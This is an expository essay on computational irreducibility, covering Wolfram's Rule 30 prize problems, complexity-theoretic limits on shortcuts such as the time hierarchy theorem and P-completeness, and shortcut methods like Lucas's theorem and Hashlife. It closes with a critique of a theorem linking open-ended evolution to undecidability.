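Nobody has proved that any natural system is irreducible in this sense. Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving irreducibility even for an explicit mathematical function. Their candidates included 2ⁿ, n! (the product of the first n numbers), the nth prime, Rule 30 and Rule 110. 2ⁿ and the nth prime were poor choices, because repeated squaring gives 2ⁿ without computing most of the smaller powers, and mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a given number without listing them all.

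In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) accepts that a machine can compute 3ⁿ or n! without going through all the earlier values, and offers a harder candidate for irreducibility. The function f(n) is the first bit of the sum obtained by adding the kth binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n. It seems that any program has to work through all the earlier values to find f(n), but Zwirn writes only that the function "could well be" irreducible.

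The 2013 paper also tightens the definitions. In the earlier version, f(i) only had to appear somewhere on the tape as part of a longer string, a condition that means very little if f(i) is a single 0 or 1. In the 2013 version, the machine must write each value after a special marker on a separate output tape, whose head can move only right. Zwirn also introduces "computational analogy", a relation that groups functions with the same irreducibility and the same computational complexity.

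Another change addresses the possibility that the efficient machine might not exist. Manuel Blum proved that for some specially constructed problems, every program has a much faster alternative, which has a much faster alternative in turn, and so on forever. Zwirn therefore considers only functions that have a fastest program up to a constant factor, and hopes that these form a very large set. The function that lists all rows of a typical elementary automaton up to row n is one of them, because those rows contain about n² cells and a two-tape machine can write them in about n² steps.

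Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that the process leading from inanimate matter to life might be irreducible. If it is, they argue, nobody could "understand" life in the sense of being able to predict the outcome from the initial conditions. They give no evidence that the process is irreducible.

### Changing the representation

Another objection is that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with reducible rules and built an equivalent version that appears irreducible. They noted that it would be more convincing to turn one of Wolfram's irreducible automata into an equivalent reducible system.

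Changing the representation can easily make an irreducible process look reducible if we ignore the computation needed to translate between the two versions. If each row of Rule 30 is labelled with its step number, the process becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, which anyone can forecast, but turning the label "one billion" back into a row of cells is the original problem. When translation takes little computation, a shortcut for one version is also a shortcut for the other, so both are reducible and one only looked irreducible. The game is a good reason not to judge irreducibility by appearance, but it doesn't show that the property itself changes with the representation once the computation needed for translation is included.

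### The Rule 30 problems

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30. In this elementary automaton a new cell is black (1) if the cell above and to the left differs in colour from "at least one of the other two cells above is black". In symbols, with p, q and r for the left, middle and right cells, the new value is the remainder of p + q + r + qr when divided by 2. From a single black cell the pattern begins:

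| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

All three problems are about the centre column, which looks random. Problem 1 is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but Wolfram points to another automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least a million.

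Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. When the columns are neighbours, they determine the column to their left, and so every column further left. If both repeated from some step on, all of those columns would repeat from the same step. A column far enough to the left is still white a full period after that step, so it would have to stay white forever, but the edge of the pattern eventually reaches every column. The argument doesn't work for a single column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column can't settle on one colour, but doesn't rule out any longer period.

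Problem 2 is to determine whether black and white are equally common in the long run. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. If the starting row is random, it is easy to prove that every block of colours appears equally often in each column, but nobody has found a way to extend this result to a starting row with a single black cell.

Problem 3 is whether finding the nth cell of the centre column takes at least order n effort. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates. For comparison, dropping the term qr from the formula gives Rule 150, which has a simple solution. If the rows are numbered from 1, the cell next to the centre in row n is black exactly when n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. One billion ends in nine zeros in binary, so the cell in row one billion is black, and working this out takes only about log n steps.

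Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 has no such solution. He has tried neural networks, statistical tests of randomness and large families of simple programs on the centre column, and none of them found a pattern. For many years his company's software used finite versions of Rule 30 to generate random numbers, and nobody reported a genuine failure of randomness. This is evidence against an easy shortcut, but ruling out every shortcut would require a lower bound on the number of steps any program needs. Wolfram notes that almost all known bounds of this kind are weak, often amounting to the log n steps needed to read the digits of n. He also expects a proof that Rule 30 is universal. Nobody has one yet, and it wouldn't settle the matter because it would concern other starting states.

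Even if the answer to Problem 3 is yes, Rule 30 could still have a large shortcut. A method that took n^1.5 steps would be consistent with a yes, and for the billionth cell it would need about 30,000 times fewer steps than the n² updates of direct simulation. Wolfram calls the choice of n "somewhat arbitrary" and doesn't doubt that some method beats n².

Recent work has found order near the edges of the pattern. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a representation of the diagonals that gives the nth cell of any fixed diagonal in about log n operations. But each centre cell lies on a new diagonal, and the representation has to be computed first. The diagonals also quickly become complicated, and the 54th from the right edge repeats only every 4,194,304 rows, according to *Rule 30*, a page by Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a project working on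 Problem 1.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple formulas for the centre column. A machine with a few internal states can apply the formula for Rule 150 by reading the binary digits of n from the right. For Rule 30, the first 131,072 centre cells are enough to prove that any machine of this type needs at least 8,191 states. This does not rule out larger machines or other kinds of program.

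The Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project listed all three problems as open in October 2026, and no solution seems to have appeared since. Rule 30 is not among the headings in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, a selection of results that an internal OpenAI model produced. The selection does include a method for multiplying two n-digit integers in fewer than order n log n steps, which Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 was impossible.

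## Complexity proofs: when a forecast can be faster than simulation

### The halting proof with a timer

Nobody has found a lower bound that would settle Wolfram's third question about Rule 30, but there is one for universal machines that rests on no unproved assumption. The bound follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, and applies to any single method that has to forecast every program.

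The theorem makes precise the idea that a computer with more time can solve more problems. Let n be the length of the input, f(n) any ordinary running time greater than n, and g(n) any function that grows faster than log n. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, a two-tape Turing machine can solve some yes-or-no problems in order f(n)g(n) steps that no such machine can solve in order f(n) steps. For example, some problems are solvable in order n² log² n steps but not in order n² steps.

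The proof adds a timer to the halting proof:

1. Write a program D that takes a program text p of length n and runs p on its own text. A timer stops the run after n² log² n steps.
2. If p answers "yes" before the timer runs out, D answers "no". In every other case D answers "yes".
3. Suppose a program Q gives the same answers as D in order n² steps. Running a program inside another slows it down by a factor of about log n, so D needs order n² log n steps to run Q to the end.
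4. Pad the text of Q with comments until n is so large that the timer allows more steps than this. When D receives the padded text, it has time to finish running Q, and then it gives the opposite answer. So Q doesn't give the same answers as D after all.

This D can exist because the timer guarantees that it stops, whereas the D in the original proof contained the impossible program H. However, no program can give this D's answers much sooner. D's task is to forecast what a program will answer within a set number of steps, so running the program is nearly the fastest general way to make that forecast.

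Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no method can speed up an efficient universal machine on all its inputs by more than a factor of about log² n, where n is the input length. For an input of a million symbols, that factor is about 400, while a run of n² steps is a trillion steps long.

A proposed general shortcut fails on an artificial program like D, so it may still work very well on the one process a forecaster cares about.

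### Small speed-ups and endless ones

A simulation is easy to speed up by a constant factor. By the linear speed-up theorem, if a Turing machine solves a problem in f(n) steps, another machine solves it in εf(n) + n steps, for any positive ε, however small. The method is to pack several cells into one. In an elementary cellular automaton, one can treat each block of ten cells as a single cell with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 colours. A block's state ten steps later depends only on the block and its two neighbours, so one look-up in a larger table replaces ten steps. The table has about a billion entries, which must be computed first. The gain is only tenfold however long the run, so a speed-up counts as a shortcut only if it saves more than a constant factor.

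Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no fastest program, and that the gain from switching to a faster one can be very large. For any computable function r, however fast it grows, there is a problem such that whenever one program solves it in T(n) steps, another solves it in T′(n) steps, with r(T′(n)) ≤ T(n) for all large enough n. If r(x) is 2ˣ and the first program needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a sufficiently long input, the second needs at most 1,000.

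A process that computed the answers to such a problem one after another would therefore never be irreducible, because there would always be a faster method. But Blum also showed that no procedure can turn every program for such a problem into a much faster one, so there would be no systematic way to find the faster methods. Nobody has suggested that evolution or a soup of programs is such a process.

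### Forecasting with many processors

In a one-dimensional automaton, the state of one cell at step t can depend on a triangle of about t² earlier cells. A single processor takes order t² steps to fill in this triangle. With one processor per cell, each row takes one step, so the forecast takes order t steps, as long as the process itself. A shortcut would have to take something like log² t steps, which is about 900 for a billion rows.

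Computer scientists study this question with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the input length n. NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in time at most a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that is polynomial in n. Every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are outside NC because their steps must be done in order. Moore and Nordahl, in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, write that a proof of P = NC would be almost as surprising as a proof of P = NP. It seems that no one has proved that P and NC differ. P versus NP was also still open in late November 2026, according to Maier (2026). *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier's paper, describes three proven barriers that rule out whole families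 of proof techniques.

A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be quickly translated into it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, then every problem in P would be in NC. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from the truth values of its inputs. A Turing machine's run of t steps translates into a circuit about t levels deep. It is hard to see how anyone could find the output of an arbitrary circuit without working through it level by level.

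One can prove that predicting an automaton is P-complete by building circuits out of its starting cells. Moore's *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for a three-dimensional grid in which each cell takes the majority value among itself and its six neighbours. Blocks of 1s form a wire with a trough of 0s along it. Turning one cell in the trough to 1 gives the next cell a majority of 1s, so a signal travels down the wire. Where three wires meet, the junction is an OR gate if the central cell starts one 1 short of a majority, and an AND gate if it starts two short.

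How hard prediction is depends on the dimension. In one dimension it is easy, because a run of two or more equal cells never changes. Moore left the two-dimensional case open, because wires on a flat surface can't cross, and evaluating flat circuits with only AND and OR gates is in NC.

Moore and Nordahl do the same for a lattice gas, a simple model of a fluid in which particles move on a square grid and turn by 90 degrees when they collide head-on. A particle's presence stands for "true" and its absence for "false". They also consider whether a smaller speed-up is possible. If a parallel method could forecast t steps in time of order t^α, with α below 1/2, then every problem in P would have a polynomial parallel speed-up, which is also considered unlikely. This does not rule out methods that take time between √t and t, but Moore and Nordahl conjecture that none exists.

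Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal did not show that predicting it is P-complete, because the proof's simulation of a Turing machine is too slow. It imitates the Turing machine through a chain of simpler machines, one of which stores the contents of the tape in unary, writing the number 1,000 as 1,000 marks. A computation of t steps can therefore take a number of rows exponential in t. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a chain with only a polynomial slowdown, which proved that predicting Rule 110 from a given starting row is P-complete.

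### From universality to "no shortcuts"

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses these ideas to argue that machine learning needs more sequential computation, not only more parallel computation. It says that because Rule 110, one of its examples, is Turing-complete, finding the value of a cell at row N "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts".

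Turing-completeness alone doesn't rule out a shortcut. The universal machine that pauses for longer and longer between its real moves is also Turing-complete, yet a forecast can save an enormous number of steps by skipping the pauses. The argument requires P-completeness, which Neary and Woods proved for Rule 110 and which Liu and colleagues cite for other automata. Even with that premise, the conclusion would still be too strong, for several reasons.

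This limit on parallel forecasting depends on the assumption that P and NC differ, as Liu and colleagues state. Even if they do differ, a parallel method could still take only t^0.9 or √t steps, fewer than the t steps of simulation. P-completeness also sets no useful limit on a single processor. The circuit value problem is P-complete, yet one processor can solve it in time roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. No one has ruled out that a single processor could find the state of a Rule 110 cell at step t in order t steps instead of order t².

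The proof builds a circuit into the starting row, so it shows only that no fast parallel method works for all starting rows, unless P = NC. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel algorithm may handle most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be much easier to get. The proof also doesn't apply if the starting row is always a single 1, because the only input is then the number t and there is no way to build a circuit into the row.

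### Rule 90

Some automata have shortcuts even though their patterns look intricate. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. From a single 1 the pattern begins:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

Each 1 in effect sends a copy of itself left and right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel. A cell is therefore 1 exactly when an odd number of paths lead to it from the start. A path of t moves, k of them to the right, ends 2k − t places right of the centre. The number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(t,k) = t!/(k!(t − k)!). For t = 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and only the two outer ones are odd, which agrees with the last row of the table.

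A theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878 makes it possible to determine whether C(t,k) is odd without calculating it. C(t,k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. For example, t = 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000 in binary. For the cell 128 places in from the left edge, k is 64, or 1000000 in binary. Its only 1 is in the seventh place from the right, where t also has a 1, so the cell is 1. Two places further in, k is 65, which ends in a 1 where t ends in a 0, so that cell is 0. Comparing about 20 binary digits replaces about 10¹² cell updates. Since t has seven 1s, 2⁷ values of k meet the condition, so row one million contains exactly 128 1s.

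The shortcut also works for other starting rows. Two steps of Rule 90 are equivalent to one step that uses the cells two places away instead of the adjacent ones, because the two paths that return to the middle cancel. Repeating this argument gives jumps of 4, 8, 16 and any higher power of 2. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2, from 524,288 down to 64, so seven jumps are enough. To find one cell in row one million, a forecaster only has to check whether an odd number of 128 particular starting cells are 1. The shortcut saves less work when t has more 1s in binary. At step 1,048,575, all twenty binary digits are 1s, so the forecaster has to read 1,048,576 starting cells.

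### Beyond addition

Moore (2018), in *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata*, extends such jumps to a large family of rules. If a rule adds its neighbours' values in any finite commutative group, such as the remainders after division by 12, one processor can find a cell's value at step t in order t steps instead of t², and about t processors can find it in order log t. These automata obey superposition, so a forecaster can work out the effect of each starting cell separately and add the results. Moore also finds rules that violate superposition but still have shortcuts, which he calls quasi-linear. On one processor, some of these take order t log t or t log² t steps, and others take order t^α with α below 2.

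In *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones*, Moore and Pnin (2018) split more complicated rules into layers. The bottom layer evolves on its own. The layer above follows a linear rule, but the state of the bottom layer determines which linear rule applies at each place and time. Once a forecaster knows the whole history of the bottom layer, she can calculate how much each cell in the upper layer influences each later cell. She starts with influences over one step and combines them in pairs to get influences over two steps, then four, then eight. About log t doublings cover a run of t steps, and each doubling takes about log t parallel steps, so the forecast takes order log² t parallel steps.

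The method covers some behaviour that looks random. In Rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The pattern contains defects that wander like particles in a gas and disappear when two meet. Moore and Pnin can predict the motion of these defects in order log² t parallel steps.

Rules that look alike can differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (Formenti, Goles and colleagues, 2026) studies automata that apply a one-dimensional rule alternately along the rows and columns of a grid, where a 1 never changes back. The prediction problem is in NC for seven of the eight simplest rules, and its difficulty for the eighth is unknown. One of the seven stops changing after two steps, so forecasting a cell requires checking only the cells around it. Prediction for a majority rule is in NC when each cell depends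 only on its nearest neighbours, but becomes P-complete when the neighbourhood is slightly wider.

Intrinsic universality rules out one kind of shortcut without an unproved assumption. An intrinsically universal automaton can imitate every other cellular automaton by using a block of cells for each imitated cell, which is a stronger property than Turing-completeness. In *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata*, Goles, Meunier and colleagues (2009) suppose that Alice knows the left part of the starting row and Bob knows the rest, and ask how many bits they must exchange to determine a later cell. For Rule 90, one bit is enough. Each calculates what the cell would be if the other's part were all 0s, then Alice sends her result and Bob adds it to his. For intrinsically universal automata, Goles and colleagues prove that the number of bits must grow in proportion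 to the length of the row, so no short summary of half the row is enough to forecast such an automaton in general. But Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, so the proof does not limit how fast someone who knows the whole row can find the answer.

### Hashlife

The Game of Life, which John Conway invented in 1970, is universal, and yet a forecaster can often leap far ahead in it. It runs on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In 1984 Bill Gosper published an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, that gives exact results and never works out the same block of cells twice. For an 8 × 8 block it proceeds as follows:

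1. The aim is to find the central 4 × 4 square two steps later. Influence travels one cell per step, so nothing outside the block can affect that square in time.
2. Divide the block into nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks and find the central 2 × 2 square of each one step later.
3. Arrange the nine results into four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks and find their central squares after one more step. Together these form the required 4 × 4 square.
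4. Store the answer, so that the next time an identical block turns up, anywhere in the grid or at any time, one look-up replaces the calculation.

Stored results for 8 × 8 blocks make it possible to advance a 16 × 16 block four steps at once. The number of steps doubles each time the side doubles, so a block with a side of 2³² cells can advance about a billion steps at once.

How much work Hashlife saves depends on the pattern. One glider gun, for example, emits a small moving shape called a glider every 30 steps. Its history contains only a limited number of different blocks of each size, so the work grows roughly with the number of times the step count doubles, which is about 30 for a billion steps. Few blocks recur in a region that looks random, so Hashlife does about as much work there as ordinary simulation and needs more memory.

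So even though Life is universal, some of its starting states are reducible. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which ones, because the algorithm exploits repetition wherever it occurs. This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, because other starting states carry out the computation of a program like D.

### Shortcuts that nobody expected

When neither algebra nor repetition helps, the usual evidence for irreducibility is that people have looked for a shortcut without finding one. Two of the most thoroughly studied calculations in computer science show that this evidence can be weak.

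The Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of its frequencies. The fast method James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 takes order n log n steps. Finding an equally fast way to multiply two n-digit integers took longer. Schönhage and Strassen's 1971 method took order n log n log log n steps, Martin Fürer improved on it in 2007, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in a paper published in 2021. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that this bound was "widely believed to be optimal".

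The multiplication algorithm in OpenAI's collection takes fewer than order n log n steps. OpenAI released it on 6 October 2026, together with an AI-found algorithm that does the same for the Fourier transform. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) says that the two algorithms broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Harvey gives the new running time for multiplication as order n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε equal to 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version. The practical gain is tiny. Even for numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, the factor saved differs from 1 by only about one part in 10⁵⁴. Harvey still calls the improvement enormous, because as n grows it eventually exceeds all the gains made since 1971 by an exponential margin. The algorithm would barely speed up any real forecast, but it refutes experts' half-century-old belief that multiplication could not be done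 in fewer than order n log n steps.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI found almost exactly how many gates the Fourier transform needs. The result, described in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), applies to circuits in which each gate computes a weighted sum of two earlier values. These circuits need at least order n√(log n) gates, and order n(log n)^(1/2+δ) gates are enough for any δ greater than 0. A computer has checked the proof. When n is a million, √(log n) is roughly 4.5, so the new circuits could reduce the gate count by at most a factor of four or five, ignoring constant factors.

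Mathematicians had already proved that n log n gates were necessary, but only for restricted circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 bound, for example, assumed that no weight in the circuit exceeded 1 in absolute value. The proof was correct, and faster circuits are possible only because they can use larger weights. The known lower bound for Rule 30's centre column also covers only a restricted kind of machine.

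Experts can also expect a larger shortcut than exists. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes order n³ operations, and in the late 1960s Strassen surprised mathematicians with a method that takes about n^2.81. Many later came to expect that the exponent could be lowered to 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this. In October OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4 is possible, and in November that no lower exponent is. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 reduces the number of operations from about 10¹² to 10⁹, ignoring constant factors.

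Aaronson had expected that proving any exponent above 2 would not be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. Strong lower bounds are therefore more attainable than many researchers thought. The new bounds apply to methods that must handle every signal or every pair of matrices. Nobody has published a comparable bound for a process with one fixed starting state, where the only input is the number of steps.

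## Proofs that link open-ended evolution to undecidability

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues link undecidability to open-endedness by starting from growing complexity instead of universality. Later papers cite their work, a 2016 preprint published in *Artificial Life* in 2018, as the proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. The central theorem holds, but ordinary computable systems can't satisfy its conditions, so it has less bearing on evolution than the paper's title suggests.

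### Systems, environments and adaptation

A computable dynamical system consists of a starting state M₀ and a program S that returns the state Mₜ for any time t. Time advances in whole steps. The theorems concern systems that never repeat a state, which need infinitely many states. (Finite systems are the subject of *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*.)

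The environment E is whatever the system has to cope with, and it may change over time. To say how well the system copes, the paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x) and measured in bits. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The system is ε-adapted at time t if

K(E(t)|Mₜ) ≤ ε.

In other words, a program of at most ε bits can work out the environment from the system's state. The paper's example is an organism that has to find food at position (j,k) on a grid. Its DNA is the state, and the program stands for the biochemical rules that turn DNA into behaviour. If the program fits into ε bits and outputs (j,k), the organism is adapted, even if it contains no map of the grid. Hernández Orozco (2018) covers the same results in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Probability-Driven and Open-Ended Evolution*, and calls this condition necessary but not sufficient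 for adaptation.

A system converges if it is adapted at every time from some point on. It converges weakly if it is adapted at infinitely many times δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …, possibly with long gaps between them. Weak convergence suits a changing environment, where organisms can fall behind and catch up again.

### Why counting is not enough

The paper first defines evolution as open-ended, relative to a complexity measure C, if for every time t there is a time t′ with C(Mₜ′) > C(Mₜ), so that complexity eventually exceeds every level.

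A program that outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on meets this definition when C is Kolmogorov complexity. There are only finitely many programs of at most k bits, so only finitely many numbers have a complexity of k or less, and the output eventually exceeds them all. Any other system that never repeats a state meets the definition for the same reason.

The counter's complexity also keeps collapsing, though. A typical number with a million binary digits takes about a million bits to describe. The next power of 2, a 1 followed by a million 0s, takes a few dozen. Strong open-ended evolution rules out such collapses. In the thesis's wording, a sequence n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on needs an allowance γ(j) for drops, such that

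C(nᵢ) ≤ C(nⱼ) + γ(j) whenever i ≤ j,

and C(nⱼ) − γ(j) must not stay below any fixed bound along any infinite subsequence. The smallest possible allowance at j is the drop from the highest complexity so far. If the record is 100 and the complexity is now 60, the drop is 40 and the difference is 20. These differences have to grow without limit, so in the long run the complexity must stay above half its record, by an ever larger margin. It must also leave every fixed level behind for good.

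### Three measures and three strings

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, which hardly anyone would call complex in the everyday sense. The paper therefore uses three other measures, which give low values to random and regular strings alike. Three strings of a million bits show how they work:

- The regular string is a million 0s.
- The random string is the record of a million coin tosses.
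- The structured string is the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than 500,000 bits prints within BB(250,000) steps.

BB(j), the busy beaver function, is the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most j bits runs. Program size is measured here in bits instead of machine states. The structured string exists because there are far fewer programs under 500,000 bits than strings of a million bits.

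Let BB(250,000) be the longest running time of any halting program of 250,000 bits or fewer, and consider the first string that no program under 500,000 bits prints within that many steps. This string's Kolmogorov complexity is about 250,000 bits. A program of roughly that length can contain the longest-running program of 250,000 bits, run every program under 500,000 bits for the same number of steps, and print the first string that none of them prints. No program of 250,000 bits or fewer can print the string, because it would have to do so within BB(250,000) steps, and every program under 500,000 bits needs more steps than that.

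Moshe Koppel's measure, sophistication, splits the description of a string into a model, which holds the structure, and data, which holds the rest. Formally, soph_c(x) is the length of the shortest program p that halts on every input and outputs x from some data y, where p and y together are at most c bits longer than K(x). For the 0s, the model is "print a million 0s". For the coin tosses, it is "print the following data", and all million bits are data. For the structured string, nearly all 250,000 bits must go into the model. If p did not have to halt on every input, a general-purpose interpreter could serve as the model for every string, and the sophistication would always be small.

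Sophistication can change a lot when c changes slightly. Coarse sophistication avoids the choice of c by taking the smallest value of

2|p| + |y| − K(x),

where |p| and |y| are the lengths of the model and the data. Each bit of the model now costs twice as much as a bit of data. For the coin tosses, |y| and K(x) nearly cancel. For the structured string, twice 250,000 minus 250,000 leaves 250,000.

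Busy beaver logical depth penalizes running time instead. It is the smallest value of |p| − K(x) + j over all programs p that print x within BB(j) steps. A program for the structured string either runs for more than BB(250,000) steps, which makes j greater than 250,000, or has at least 500,000 bits, which is 250,000 more than K(x). The depth is about 250,000 in both cases.

| String of a million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication, coarse sophistication and busy beaver depth |
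|---|---|---|
| A million 0s | A few dozen | A few dozen at most |
| A million coin tosses | About 1,000,000 | A few dozen at most |
| Structured string | About 250,000 | About 250,000 |

(The figures ignore constants that depend on the programming language.)

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved that the coarse sophistication and busy beaver depth of an n-bit string differ by at most order log n, as *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) report in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that strings of nearly maximal sophistication encode the halting problem for smaller programs. The structured string is an example. Its shortest program runs longer than every halting program of up to 250,000 bits, so any program of that size still running after that time will never halt.

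What counts as structure may also depend on the observer. *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory* repeats Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's example of a patterned necktie, on which a dry cleaner may notice the coffee and wine stains more than the pattern.

### The proof

The proof begins by showing that a state is about as complex as the time at which it occurs. Given S, M₀ and t, a short program can compute Mₜ. Given S, M₀ and Mₜ, another short program can run the system from the start until Mₜ appears, and return t. So K(Mₜ) and K(t) differ by at most a constant, which depends on the system but not on t.

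The next step concerns the first time δ at which a system converges. Suppose a program D can decide whether the system has converged at any given time. Then a program can try t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and return the first t for which D answers "yes". This gives

K(δ) ≤ K(D) + K(S) + K(E) + K(M₀) + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant. If the terms on the right add up to 2,000 bits, δ may have billions of digits, but a description of 2,000 bits must be enough to generate them all. A convergence time more complex than this is one that D can't find. The paper proves that such times exist by the same kind of reduction as in the example of the blue organism. The system stays in an unadapted state while it simulates a machine, and switches to an adapted one when the machine halts.

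For systems that keep adapting to a changing environment, the proof concerns the whole sequence of adaptation times. Suppose these times are the square numbers, so that δᵢ = i². If i is a typical number of a million bits, the shortest description of i² is about "square the following number" plus the digits of i. The squaring instruction is the model and the digits are the data. Almost all of the description is data, so i² has low sophistication. The same is true of any computable sequence of distinct numbers, because the program that generates the sequence can serve as the model and the index i as the data. There are infinitely many incompressible indices, so the sophistication of the terms in every such sequence falls to at most order log log i infinitely often. For an index of a million bits, that is about 20 times a constant.

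Suppose a program could list a system's adaptation times in order. Another program could then list the system's states at those times, which are all different. For random indices of a million bits, these states have a complexity of a few dozen. But some indices of that length are structured and produce states with a complexity in the hundreds of thousands. The sequence therefore keeps falling from high records to very low values, which strong open-ended evolution forbids. The paper reaches the contradiction by comparing growth rates, but the drops show it more directly. Theorem 21 concludes that if a weakly converging system shows strong open-ended evolution by these measures, no program can compute its sequence of adaptation times.

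Corollary 22 extends this result to partial lists. If a sequence has strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list infinitely many of its adaptation times, even if it is allowed to miss most of them. Every infinite subsequence also has strong open-ended evolution, so Theorem 21 applies to each one. An algorithm that listed infinitely many adaptation times would produce a computable subsequence, which Theorem 21 rules out.

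Hernández-Orozco and colleagues define the "adapted behaviour" at a given time as the program that derives the environment from the adapted state at that time. They argue that under strong open-ended evolution, the sequence of these behaviours is also uncomputable. They present this as a path to emergence, since nobody could derive the later behaviours from the initial rules.

### Recognising adaptation and computing a state

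Theorem 21 concerns the list of times at which the system is adapted. It doesn't prevent anyone from finding the state at step n, which the program S returns by definition, and it gives no lower bound on the number of steps this takes. The "irreducibility" in the paper's title refers to sequences that no computable method can generate, whereas Wolfram's conjecture is about processes that have no shortcut. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an observer has to run a soup of programs to know what it will contain after a billion epochs.

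The soup also shows how slowly complexity grows in the paper's sense. If a pseudo-random generator with a short seed produces the starting bytes, then the code, the seed and the epoch number determine every later state. Any epoch number up to a billion takes about 40 bits to write down, including the bits that mark where it ends. Over the first billion epochs, the soup's Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't exceed the length of the code and seed by much more than 40 bits, whatever replicators appear and take over. The three other measures can exceed Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so the same limit, plus a constant, applies to them.

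Hernández-Orozco and colleagues anticipate the objection that K(t) grows only like log t, a rate that information theorists often treat as insignificant. They reply that one second in the modelled system may correspond to exponentially many computational steps. But if a program can convert seconds into steps, the conversion adds only that program's length to the complexity, so the reply helps only if the conversion is uncomputable.

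### Whether a computable system can meet the conditions

Corollary 22 is hard to reconcile with the definition of adaptation. The following argument uses only the paper's definitions but does not appear in the paper.

Although no program computes K exactly, K can be approximated from above, by running all short programs and noting which ones produce the desired output. The same method confirms adaptation:

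1. List all the programs of at most ε bits. There are fewer than 2 to the power of ε + 1 of them.
2. Run every program on every state Mₜ in turns, giving each pair a few more steps in every round, so that a program that never halts doesn't hold up the others.
3. Whenever a program outputs E(t) from Mₜ, print t.

If the system and the environment are both computable, this procedure eventually prints every time at which the system is adapted, so adaptation at a given time is semi-decidable. A weakly converging system has infinitely many such times, and the procedure lists them all. According to Corollary 22, no algorithm can list infinitely many such times for a system whose adapted states show strong open-ended evolution. The adapted states of a computable system in a computable environment therefore never show strong open-ended evolution, which makes the theorem and its corollary only vacuously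 true.

If strong open-ended evolution has to hold for the whole history instead of only the adapted states, an even shorter argument works without involving the environment. The sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … is itself a computable sequence of distinct states, and every such sequence keeps dropping back to low complexity.

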